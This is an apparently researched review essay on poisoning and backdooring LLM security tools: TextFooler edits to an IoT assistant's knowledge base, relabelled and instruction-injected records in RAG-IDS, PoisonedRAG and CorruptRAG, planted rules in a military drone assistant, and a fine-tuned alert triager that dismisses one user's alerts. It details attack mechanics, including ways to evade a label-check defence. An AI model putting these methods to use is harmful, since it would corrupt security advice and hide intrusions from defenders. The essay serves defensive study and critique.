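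The random forest was the best of nine detectors on both datasets, with a macro-F1 of 0.925 on Edge-IIoTset and 0.810 on CICIoT2023. The CICIoT2023 score is lower because some attacks are very rare in that dataset, a weakness that *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* also notes. Only 263 of the dataset's 5.1 million test records show a malicious file upload, and the random forest detected a fifth of them.

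The assistant keeps its attack descriptions and device specifications in two small stores. The descriptions come from research papers and official sources such as NIST. The software uses the name of the attack or device to search each store by embedding. It adds the closest entries to a prompt, along with the attack's name, the traffic measurements, and instructions to write a paragraph of analysis and a list of fixes with code.

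Some Edge-IIoTset records also contain text that the sender wrote, such as the contents of a login form, and the software copies this text into the prompt. An outsider could therefore try prompt injection on the same assistant without changing the knowledge base. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta tested only poisoning.

### How the attack chooses its words

The attack has four steps:

1. Paraphrase. ChatGPT-5 Instant writes 30 versions of each of 18 attack descriptions. The versions must keep the technical details but not name the attack.
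2. Train a substitute. The researchers use these texts to train BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to name an attack from its description. BERT named 105 of 108 test descriptions correctly, and all three errors involved closely related floods of TCP traffic.
3. Swap words. A program called TextFooler replaces words in each original description until BERT names the wrong attack.
4. Replace. The altered descriptions take the place of the originals in the knowledge base.

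The attacker needs BERT as a substitute because TextFooler must test many versions of a text against a classifier's confidence score, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which writes prose in this system, doesn't provide one. An attacker can also run BERT privately, so the practice attempts leave no trace at the victim's company.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler to find the words that matter most to a classifier. The program deletes each word in turn and measures how far confidence in the correct label falls. As long as the deletion does not itself change the label, the importance of word w is:

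importance(w) = F(text) − F(text without w)

Here F is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. TextFooler starts with the most important word and uses embeddings to find up to 50 synonyms. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and do not change the embedding of the whole text too much. If any of the remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the text closest to the original. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

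The method works well against the classifier it attacks. On one set of film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words.

### Port scanning with five words changed

In a port scan, an attacker probes a device's ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections, to learn which services it runs. TextFooler changed only five words in the description of this attack, the fewest for any description. It replaced "port" or "ports" with "interface" or "interfaces" in three places, and both "open" and "available" with "exposed". BERT then classified the text as a description of vulnerability scanning, in which an attacker looks for known weaknesses.

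The new description is partly false, because an interface is a device's connection to a network, such as its Wi-Fi adapter, and a single interface can serve thousands of ports. A network engineer would probably disagree with Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta that their changes preserve meaning.

This is a known problem with TextFooler. Jin and colleagues' raters gave its altered film reviews 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. But in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people rated individual word swaps, and only 22% to 24% of TextFooler's passed as keeping the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) suggests a reason for the difference: people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

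With the original description, ChatGPT-5 Thinking connected the traffic to port scanning and recommended, among other measures, a dedicated port-scan detector. With the altered description, it cited much the same evidence but described the attack as a search for exposed interfaces. It still proposed sensible firewall rules and automatic blocking, but it left out that detector and did not give full code for some fixes. The researchers gave the first answer 10 out of 10 and the second 8. ChatGPT-5 Instant, acting as a judge, scored the answers 10 and 8.5.

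### Scores before and after

The scoring rubric has ten points:

| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Attack analysis and threat understanding | 3 | Identifying the attack, its signs in the traffic and its consequences |
| Mitigation quality and practicality | 3 | Fixes that follow known defences and suit the attack and the device |
| Technical depth and security awareness | 2 | Correct account of how the attack, protocols and controls work |
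| Clarity, structure and justification | 2 | Ordered reasoning without unsupported statements |

Eight language models and the researchers scored the answers for 28 scenarios, 13 from Edge-IIoTset and 15 from CICIoT2023. The relative loss is the drop in score divided by the score before the attack.

| Dataset | Graders | Before | After | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 | 6.3% |
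| Edge-IIoTset | Humans | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 | 10.7% |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 | 11.0% |
| CICIoT2023 | Humans | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 | 12.8% |

The assistant's original tests used the same rubric to compare ChatGPT-o3 with DeepSeek-R1, so the effect of the poisoning can be compared with the gap between the two models. The model judges scored DeepSeek-R1 lower by 1.69 points on Edge-IIoTset and 1.62 on CICIoT2023, a larger difference than the poisoning made. The human graders scored it lower by only 0.73 and 0.90 points, which is less than the effect of the poisoning.

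Both kinds of grader recorded a larger loss on CICIoT2023 than on Edge-IIoTset, possibly because the traffic data differ. An Edge-IIoTset prompt can include direct evidence, such as a password attempt in a web form, so the model can work out what happened without the description. CICIoT2023 supplies summary numbers, so the model may rely more on the stored text. The study did not test this explanation.

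### Other reasons the scores might fall

The human graders knew what result would count as a successful attack, and they describe no step to hide which answer was which. In the original tests, human graders scored the weaker answers higher than the model judges did, giving DeepSeek-R1 8.85 on Edge-IIoTset against the models' 8.19. In the attack study, they scored the weaker answers lower than the models did, at 8.69 against 9.23. The answers were different, so this shift suggests bias but does not prove it. Scores from graders with no stake in the result would have been more convincing.

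The printed judging template gives the model judges the attack scenario first, then the pre-attack answer, then the post-attack answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed a judge's choice in up to 53% of pairs. When the source article came before the summaries, three of four judges leaned towards the summary listed first. If the judges here also lean towards the first answer, this order exaggerates the attack's damage.

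The direction of this bias is hard to predict, though. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model strongly favoured the second. Scoring every pair in both orders would show the direction of the bias in these eight judges.

The template also always gives the judge the original description, so that the attack doesn't mislead the judge too. This is sensible, but it favours the pre-attack answer, which the assistant wrote from the same text. An answer about "interfaces" may lose marks partly because its wording differs from the original description.

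Chance could also explain the lower scores, because the researchers report only one answer from the assistant for each version of a description. A model can include a code snippet in one run and omit it in the next without any attack. All eight judges gave lower average scores after the attack on both datasets, which makes random grading errors an unlikely cause. But the judges all read the same 28 pairs of answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much the assistant's answers vary from run to run.

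The most useful missing test is a harmless rewording of the descriptions. It would have taken little extra work, since ChatGPT-5 Instant had already written 30 paraphrases of each one. If answers based on an accurate paraphrase still scored about 9.7, the false terms would be the likely cause of the loss. If they also lost a point, rewording alone would be enough to lower the score.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving a model several paraphrased copies of a document hardly changed how often it answered correctly. This result makes it less likely that rewording alone caused the drop, but the experiment added paraphrases to the original document instead of replacing it, and did not score security advice.

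Some of the measured harm is probably real, because the port-scanning answer repeated the wrong word, "interface". The harm is reported to two decimal places, but its size is much less certain than that.

### Why the damage was small

The words TextFooler chose to confuse BERT do not necessarily confuse another model. When Jin and colleagues gave two other classifiers altered film reviews that had fooled BERT, the classifiers still labelled 84% and 85% correctly, down from about 90% normally. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several such methods and found that TextFooler's examples transferred worst to other models.

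The substitute also had a different task from the target. BERT had to name the attack from the description alone, so changing a few words could lead it to the wrong name. ChatGPT-5 Thinking received the correct name at the start of its prompt, so it was unlikely to make the naming error that TextFooler's changes were meant to cause.

ChatGPT-5 Thinking also has prior knowledge of port scans. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted false write-ups about software flaws for security agents to retrieve. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging library. It accepted seven of eight claims about flaws newer than its training data. Park and colleagues conclude that a model resists a false claim when it can check the claim against the material in front of it or its prior knowledge.

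By that reasoning, descriptions of textbook attacks are a poor target for poisoning. A description of a new attack would be a better target, and the assistant's separate store of device specifications might be too. A model cannot learn from its training how much memory a particular factory controller has, so it would have to rely on the stored figure. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta left the device specifications unchanged.

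An attacker with write access could also store a harmful fix or an instruction to the model, but these are much cruder than swapping a few words, which a person checking the store might not notice. The study measured the similarity of the texts with embeddings, which gave 0.76 for the port-scanning description. It did not ask any administrators to look for the changes, and an engineer might well notice the phrase "interface scanning".

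### A correct alarm with worse advice

In RAG-IDS, poisoning can change the verdict. Here the alarm is still correct, so the harm is less serious than a missed attack, but it is harder to notice because a SOC that tracks detection rates and false alarms would see no change.

The altered answers had few obvious flaws. The researchers judged the port-scanning answer logical, well justified and free of invented facts, even though it scored two points lower. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, which could lead analysts to trust a bad answer more.

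Weak advice does more harm on IoT devices than on ordinary computers. Jamshidi, Wahab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Think Fast* that most IoT devices have little processing power, memory and energy. A fix has to work within those limits. *An Explainable XGBoost-Based Framework for IoT Attack Detection* adds that the devices are also hard to patch. An owner who can't install an update depends more on measures such as firewall rules and network separation.

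According to *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (2025), the countermeasures in CAPEC, a standard catalogue of attack patterns, are not adapted to devices with limited resources. Much of the reason for using a language model here is therefore to tailor the advice to such devices, and the poisoned answers lost marks for tailoring it less well.

If the model recommends that a battery-powered sensor log every rejected connection during a port scan, the logging could drain the battery or fill the memory, and the sensor would stop reporting. The attacker would then have caused an outage with a scan that did no damage by itself. If the advice lacks working code, someone has to write and test the missing code while the attack continues.

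Such failures are less likely on the test devices. The port-scanning scenario used a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that runs full Linux and can handle most standard firewall tools. The researchers scored the advice as text and did not apply it to a device, so a two-point loss could mean that the fix fails or only that it takes longer to set up.

### Defences the study did not try

Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta tested no defence, but their knowledge base would be fairly easy to protect because it holds a small number of descriptions that seldom need to change. Software could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved text and refuse any text that no longer matches, even if only one word has changed. This would not help if the attacker altered the text before anyone approved it, or if the knowledge base took in new threat reports every day.

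For stores that do change, *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) screens entries for unusual content. In a military IoT assistant, one planted rule corrupted 85% of the contexts given to the model. Screening kept all of them clean, raised no false alarms and added 7 milliseconds per mission. However, the screen targeted planted rules, and a genuine description with five changed words may look much more normal than a planted rule.

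Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. On five challenges where the agent had always accepted the false claim, acceptance fell to about zero. In those cases, the agent could check the source code. The IoT assistant has only the traffic data and its general knowledge, which would probably be enough for a port scan but not for an unfamiliar attack.

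To catch the harm in this study, someone would have to check the proposed fix against the device that will run it. *RAVEN* (2026), a later design that also classifies alerts and drafts fixes, uses a language model to discard irrelevant documents and has an analyst check the verdict before the system generates any fix. An altered description of port scanning would still look relevant to a port-scanning alert, and the analyst would approve the verdict because it would be correct.

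## Relabelled traffic records in a detector that looks up past cases

Unlike the IoT assistant, RAG-IDS has no random forest to protect its verdict. Its language model labels each new connection using five similar past records, so anyone who can add records to the store may be able to change the label. In August 2026, Apurba and colleagues tested this by copying real attack records and labelling the copies benign. They also tested a three-part defence, which left the scores about the same or slightly lower.

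### Two conditions for a false text

The attack adapts a method for question-answering systems from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that the search has to retrieve the planted text, and that the text, once it is in the prompt, has to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. The text began with the target question, so that it would closely match the question and be retrieved. They then added a short passage, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact to steer the model's answer. On a standard set of factual questions, the search always found texts that contained only the question, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the passage succeeded only 69% of the time, because the search found about half of them. Texts with both parts succeeded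 97% of the time, with five texts per question planted among 2.7 million.

Those conditions favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the texts the model received were usually all false. Later studies tested attackers who could plant only one text.

### How relabelling meets both conditions

The RAG-IDS store holds 2,000 records, 200 for each of ten traffic classes. Each record is a line of names and values, such as duration and packet counts, followed by the label. The template in the paper's appendix has 17 values, but the main description of the system has 77.

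The detector easily retrieves a relabelled copy of an attack record because the copy keeps the real attack's numbers, which are close to those of new attacks of the same kind. The false label then influences the detector's answer, so the attacker does not have to write a persuasive passage or an instruction.

Apurba and colleagues gave each copy the embedding of the original record. A real system might compute a new embedding from the altered text, and the word "benign" could move the copy slightly towards the genuine benign records.

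The researchers added between 20 and 600 relabelled copies, equal to 1% to 30% of the original store. They consider 1% to 5% a reasonable model of a partly compromised data feed. The 30% rate is a stress test, since signed records and human review would normally stop an attacker from adding so many.

### Three penalties for suspicious records

The defence acts after the search and before the prompt. It does not delete records but lowers the rank of suspicious ones, using three penalties:

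- The trust penalty, s₁, applies to a record whose cosine similarity to the new connection is below 0.40. It equals the shortfall.
- The label-consistency penalty, s₂, applies to a record that lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its stated class. The centre is the average embedding of the class.
- The injection penalty, s₃, gives half its weight to a match with a list of suspicious phrases and half to similarity with example attack texts.

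The software subtracts the weighted total from the record's retrieval score:

final score = retrieval score − 0.3 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)

The label check targets relabelled records directly. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its formula is:

s₂ = (distance to the stated class − distance to the nearest class) / distance to the stated class

For example, a copied attack record labelled "benign" that is 0.2 from the attack centre and 0.8 from the benign centre receives a mismatched-label penalty of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. After weighting, this lowers the record's score by 0.225. A genuine benign record that is closer to the benign centre than to any other receives no such penalty, but the software still checks whether it is unusually far from that centre.

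### Scores with and without the defence

Apurba and colleagues tested the system on 499 connections, about 50 from each class, and averaged the results over three repetitions. Without poisoning, the macro-F1 was 0.270 undefended and 0.274 defended, so the defence did not lower the score on clean data.

| Records added | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, defended | Undefended score as a share of the clean score | Defended score as a share of the clean score |
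|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 0.265 | 0.270 | 98% | 100% |
| 100 (5%) | 0.242 | 0.241 | 90% | 89% |
| 200 (10%) | 0.225 | 0.216 | 83% | 80% |
| 400 (20%) | 0.201 | 0.186 | 74% | 69% |
| 600 (30%) | 0.167 | 0.154 | 62% | 57% |

The last column shows the "recovery" that Apurba and colleagues report in their abstract, which falls from 1.0 at the lowest poisoning rate to 0.57 at the highest. This figure compares the defended system with a clean one, so it includes performance that was never lost as well as any that the defence restored. By the same measure, a system with no defence has a recovery of 0.62 at the highest poisoning rate.

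Comparing the two systems at the same poisoning rate gives a much less favourable result. The defence raised the score by 0.005 with 20 added records, well within the variation between repetitions. It made almost no difference with 100 and lowered the score slightly with 200 or more. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge these losses and suggest that demoting some records displaced useful ones.

They also switched the parts of the defence on and off at the 10% and 30% rates, in a single repetition. The trust penalty alone changed nothing, and the injection penalty alone changed little. The label check lowered the score from 0.222 to 0.210 at 10% and from 0.170 to 0.153 at 30%. In the abstract, they call this check the primary contributor to robustness. It was the part that affected the ranking, but in this test it made the ranking worse.

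The trust penalty probably had no effect because its threshold, a similarity of 0.40, was far too low. For another experiment, Apurba and colleagues measured how similar the fifth-closest record usually is to a new connection, and set a threshold of about 0.97. Records that close would never trigger the penalty. They then discarded every record below the higher threshold, and when fewer than five remained, they filled the gap from the same candidates. Macro-F1 fell to 0.188 at the 1% rate and 0.136 at the 30% rate. Demoting records worked better than discarding them, but at the higher rates, doing neither worked best.

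The defence added only about 5 milliseconds to a process that takes 1.9 seconds per connection, nearly all of it spent running the language model.

### An injected instruction among five records

Apurba and colleagues also used the store to deliver prompt injection. They altered a retrieved record by adding one of five texts, which included an instruction override, a false approval and an order claiming administrator authority. The attack succeeded in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the prompt also contained four clean records, and in 35% to 55% when it contained only the altered one.

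The likely reason is that with five retrieved records, the other four labels usually outweigh the injected text, whereas with one record, that text is the model's only evidence besides the new connection's own numbers. Retrieving more records also helped on clean data, where the reported ratios imply a macro-F1 of about 0.17 with one record and 0.27 with five.

The attacks did more damage than their low success rates suggest. With five records, the instruction override succeeded in only 1.3% of cases, but macro-F1 fell from 0.270 to 0.230. The injected text must have caused other errors, perhaps by leading the model to name the wrong attack. Those errors would matter to a SOC whose response depends on the type of attack.

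The wording of the test texts may also have made them less effective. Several refer to "this flow", which the model could take to mean the old connection, because each text is inside a stored record. The administrator text covers all connections, and it had the highest success rate among five records, at 2.4%. The difference is small, but a text written for the retrieval system might do better.

Reranking could not help when there was only one record. With five records, it worsened the results for three of the five texts. For the administrator text, macro-F1 fell from 0.240 to 0.161 after reranking. Apurba and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the order of the clean records. Another possibility is that reranking moved the hostile record to the end of the list, directly before the new connection in the prompt, where the model may have given it more weight. Removing the hostile record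 would have avoided this problem.

The injection penalty uses example texts that paraphrase the five attack texts in the test, so even a good result would have been weak evidence that the defence can handle unfamiliar wording.

### When one text outweighs the rest

Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were false and found that true texts diluted their attack. It succeeded 48% of the time with one false text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

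An attacker can also write a text that discredits the other retrieved texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question that gives the false answer and claims that sources with the correct answer are out of date. On the same set of questions, it succeeded 85% to 97% of the time across four OpenAI models. A single text in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 69% of the time when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

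More contrary evidence did not reliably stop CorruptRAG. Its success rate stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30. When they added texts with the correct answer, the success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell only from 95% to 81%, while that of PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%. The added texts repeat a claim that CorruptRAG's false text already describes as outdated.

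Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, and ten retrieved texts. The figures cover questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack, and for which it received the false text:

| System | Plain false statement | Text that also discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
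| Model that writes code to compare many passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The third system was the most resistant to the discrediting text, but it also received far more passages, typically about 2,600. Korn could not separate the effect of the extra passages from that of the more careful comparison. The agent used the same ten-result search as the simplest system and was still much harder to mislead, which suggests that the method matters. RAG-IDS resembles the simplest system in that it runs one search and gives one answer.

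These results do not show that RAG-IDS would fail as often. Traffic labels differ from encyclopaedia facts, and one of the five injected texts, which told the model to disregard earlier signs of attack, succeeded only 1.7% of the time among five records. But the other studies make it unsafe to assume that four clean records will always outweigh a false one.

Apurba and colleagues also added only one or two relabelled records to the store of 2,000. The macro-F1 stayed the same to four decimal places, which they attribute to dilution by clean records. A simpler explanation is that the search may rarely have returned the new records, because one copied attack resembles only a few of the 499 test connections.

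The test also measured general damage, while an intruder may want to hide only one connection. CorruptRAG uses a single text to target one chosen question. The equivalent for RAG-IDS would be a record labelled benign, with nearly the same measurements as the traffic the intruder plans to send. The search would probably retrieve that record when the traffic arrived, and even if the attack worked, the average over hundreds of connections would barely change. To test this threat, researchers would have to plant a record for each target and count how many targets the system then labels benign.

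### A detector that often retrieves the wrong class

RAG-IDS scored far below XGBoost even without poisoning, which limits what the poisoning results can show. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 0.10, and the clean RAG-IDS score was only about 0.17 higher. Poisoning at the 30% rate lowered the undefended system's score by 38%, which removed about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

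Retrieval was part of the problem. Hit@5 is the share of searches that return at least one record of the correct class among the first five. In a separate test on 200 connections, it was 0.19. Each class makes up a tenth of the store, so five records chosen at random would do better:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The closest record still had the correct class 17.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Including the next four records barely raised that figure, which suggests that all five usually came from the same class. Apurba and colleagues had enlarged their training data with synthetic examples that resemble existing ones. They found many near-duplicates in the store, so if the closest record had the wrong class, the other four were likely to share it.

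This also complicates the explanation of dilution. The four clean records that outweighed an injected instruction may have been near-copies of each other, with the wrong label for the new connection, so the detector could have given a wrong answer even though the attack failed. The system scored only 0.124 on the set of 200, so retrieval may have worked better on the 499 connections in the attack tests.

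Other detectors that look up past cases can score much higher than RAG-IDS. In *MA-IDS* (2026), GPT-4o retrieved rules that the system had written after earlier mistakes, and scored about 0.90 and 0.85 on two IoT datasets. In *SERA-IDS* (Islam and Dina, 2026), three small models scored 0.70 to 0.88 on versions of the same datasets. These datasets differ from the RAG-IDS dataset, which explains part of the gap. None of the scores come from tests with poisoned rules.

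A better detector could be more vulnerable to poisoning because it depends more on its store. In Islam and Dina's tests, Llama 3.1 scored 0.117 on one dataset without stored rules and 0.865 with them, so almost all of its ability came from text that an attacker might be able to change. However, a label check would be more likely to work on a store that separates the classes well.

The search in SERA-IDS returns at most one rule per class, which may limit poisoning, although its designers added this feature to improve accuracy. An attacker who planted hundreds of false benign rules could fill only one of the five places in the prompt, whereas relabelled records could fill all five in RAG-IDS. The limit would not stop a single false rule from replacing the genuine benign rule or discrediting the other four.

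SERA-IDS also screens new rules before storing them. It rates each rule from 0 to 1 on four signals, including a reputation score and a threat-activity score. It then multiplies the average rating by the share of ratings that are at least 0.5, and the rule passes only if the result is at least 0.80. If one rating is below 0.5, the result cannot exceed about 0.66, so all four ratings must be at least 0.5 for the rule to pass. This test is strict, but the signals came from a synthetic testbed instead of live services, and an attacker who can write directly to the store could bypass the screening.

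Pairing RAG-IDS with a conventional classifier, as Apurba and colleagues recommend, would not remove the risk of poisoning, because attackers can also corrupt a classifier's training data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted hidden weaknesses in detectors by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000.

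### Attackers who adapt to the label check

The label check assumes that a relabelled record stays near its original class. An attacker who knows this could look for attack traffic that already resembles normal traffic, or change a record's values until its embedding lies closer to the benign centre. The record must also be close enough to the target connection for the search to return it. In RAG-IDS, the classes overlap so much that many attack records may already meet both requirements, which would conflict if the classes were well separated.

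The overlap can also make the check penalise correctly labelled records. For example, if a correctly labelled exploit record is 0.30 from the centre of its own class and 0.25 from the centre of the denial-of-service class, its penalty is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.30, or about 0.17. Such penalties could explain why the defence lowered the score.

The attacker may not need to label attack records as benign. The response stage of RAG-IDS blocks exploits but only logs and reports fuzzers, which send a program malformed input to find faults. Relabelling exploit records as fuzzers could therefore lead the system to report an exploit without blocking it. If the centres of the two attack classes are close together, the label check would penalise the relabelled records only slightly. Apurba and colleagues described the response stage but did not test it.

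They calculated the class centres from clean data before adding any false records. In practice, an attacker who can write to the store might also be able to move the centres. Imagine that the embeddings lie on a line, with the attack centre at 0 and the benign centre at 1. The relabelled record from the earlier example is at 0.2. The attacker adds 600 false benign records, which average 0, to the 200 genuine ones at 1. If the software then recalculates the benign centre from all 800, it moves most of the way to the attack centre:

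new benign centre = (200 × 1 + 600 × 0) / 800 = 0.25

The relabelled record is now 0.05 from the benign centre and passes the check. A correctly labelled attack record at the same point is 0.2 from its own centre, so it receives a penalty of (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.2 = 0.75. The defence would demote the correctly labelled record and accept the relabelled one. Keeping a trusted copy of the original centres would prevent this, but the copy would become outdated as normal traffic changed.

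Apurba and colleagues name both the clean calibration data and the lack of adaptive attacks as limitations.

### A military rule store with perfect detection

The military IoT study from July 2026, *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, reports much better results for a different kind of store. Its assistant directs simulated drones and ground robots that guard gates. The store holds 60 rules in three categories: workflow, rules of engagement, and the capabilities of each machine. The system retrieves three rules for each command.

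The attacker does not know what the operator will ask, so each planted rule mentions drones, robots, gates and checkpoints to match as many commands as possible. A single planted rule reached most prompts, and with five, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false. Genuine rules did little to dilute the planted ones because the store was tiny and only three rules were retrieved.

The defence uses two detectors. The first, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the embeddings of the legitimate rules and flags any rule outside it. The second finds the distance from a rule to its nearest neighbour in each of the three categories, then subtracts the smallest distance from the largest. A legitimate rule should lie close to one category and far from the others, which gives a large difference, while a planted rule that mixes vocabulary from all three should give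 a small one. The second detector flags any rule with a difference below 0.17.

If either detector flags a rule, the software deletes it and takes the next one from a list of ten candidates, whereas RAG-IDS only demotes suspicious records. Together, the two detectors caught all 24 planted rules with no false alarms. The support vector machine alone also caught all 24, but with one false alarm.

The test was easier than it appears from these figures. The researchers set the 0.17 threshold inside the gap they had observed between the legitimate and planted rules. They also measured false alarms on the same 60 rules they had used to build both detectors. The formula, as written, compares each legitimate rule with a set that includes the rule itself, so the smallest distance is always zero.

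A new legitimate rule would not have that advantage. Suppose an existing workflow rule is 0.25 from the nearest engagement rule and 0.22 from the nearest capability rule. Its distance to its own category is 0, so the difference is 0.25 and the rule passes. A new workflow rule with the same distances to the other categories, but 0.12 from its nearest workflow rule, has a difference of only 0.13, so the software would permanently delete it even though it is legitimate. A team that regularly adds rules would need to know how often this happens.

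The attack was also easy to recognise because every planted rule mixed the three vocabularies. The researchers expect the support vector machine to catch rules written to fit a single category, but they leave that test to future work.

Relabelled traffic records would probably pass both military detectors. Such a record is a genuine description of an attack, so it lies within the normal range and close to one class. Only its label is wrong, and neither detector checks labels. Conversely, the RAG-IDS label check would give only a small penalty to a planted military rule that is about equally far from every category, whichever category the attacker assigned to it.

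## An alert classifier trained on mislabelled alerts

Unlike a relabelled record in the RAG-IDS store, a false label in training data changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Researchers call the resulting error a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes how a backdoored model could end up in a security operations centre. A security team for critical infrastructure triages alerts with an open model on its own computers to limit the data it sends to the cloud. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model because it scores better on a security benchmark. Whoever fine-tuned that version also trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice. An intruder who took over Alice's account could then work unnoticed.

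### Two models and 100 false labels

To test the idea, Karlsen and Eilertsen generated 1,000 short alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each has a username, a line of text and a label. They then added 100 malicious alerts about Alice with the label "benign", and kept another 100 malicious alerts about her for testing. They also used a tenth of the main dataset as test data.

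Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. A language model normally chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands. They replaced the layer that makes this choice with a small one that could produce only "1" for benign or "2" for malicious, and trained the models on that answer alone. Afterwards they copied the new weights back into the original layer so that the models could run as usual.

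| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct labels | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False labels for Alice added | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Correct labels | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | False labels for Alice added | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models look about 4.5 times as good as the untuned ones while hiding a "perfect, reliable backdoor".

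### A model that always answers "benign"

The poisoned models' results look very much like those of a program that always answers "benign". About 85% of the ordinary alerts are benign, so such a program would score about 85% on them and dismiss all of Alice's alerts.

The exact scores strengthen the suspicion. Two different models both scored 82.7%, which is expected if they always gave the same answer but would be a coincidence if each had learned to tell good alerts from bad. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and dismissed none of Alice's alerts, as a program that always answered "malicious" would. The two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the tuned models always gave the opposite answer. If that is what happened, tuning only replaced one constant answer with the other, and the team's new models would miss every attack, whereas the untuned one missed none.

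The decimals also suggest that the models were tested on 110 alerts, a tenth of the poisoned dataset. A single run on 100 alerts can give only whole percentages, but 91 out of 110 is 82.7% and 19 out of 110 is 17.3%. If so, about ten of the test alerts were probably Alice's, and the accuracy score counted the planted error as a correct answer.

Accuracy cannot settle the question, because a working detector with a real backdoor could get the same score. Suppose that 91 of the 110 test alerts have the label "benign" and 19 are malicious alerts about other users:

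| Result | Always "benign" | Working detector with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts labelled benign, answered correctly | 91 of 91 | 75 of 91 |
| Other users' malicious alerts detected | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models still detect, a figure needed to show a targeted backdoor. They do not report the macro-F1 either.

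Someone would probably notice within days if the model dismissed every alert, because the team would have none to escalate, but a model that failed only for Alice could stay in use for years.

The results for the correctly trained models need the same comparison. Karlsen and Eilertsen attribute Qwen's 71% to its difficulty with Alice's alerts, but it may have had the same difficulty with everyone's. If 15 of 100 ordinary alerts were malicious, and Qwen missed 11 of them and raised three false alarms, it would have a miss rate of 73% and an accuracy of 86%, which matches its score. If Llama missed three attacks and raised one false alarm, it would have a miss rate of 20% and an accuracy of 96%. Both models may have treated Alice like any other user.

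In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) report the missing kind of comparison for a similar attack. They trained speech-recognition models to write a false transcript whenever one particular person spoke. On Whisper-medium, the attack worked on 90.2% of that person's recordings. It misfired on only 1.7% of other people's, which shows that the model was reacting to the speaker.

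Llama's fall from 96% to 82.7% is also evidence against a narrow backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested attacks on image classifiers. Backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time and often left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, while indiscriminate label flipping noticeably lowered it.

### Evidence that a targeted version could work

The training data included 150 correctly labelled malicious alerts alongside the 100 mislabelled ones, so the models could have learned a real backdoor in which the name determined the label.

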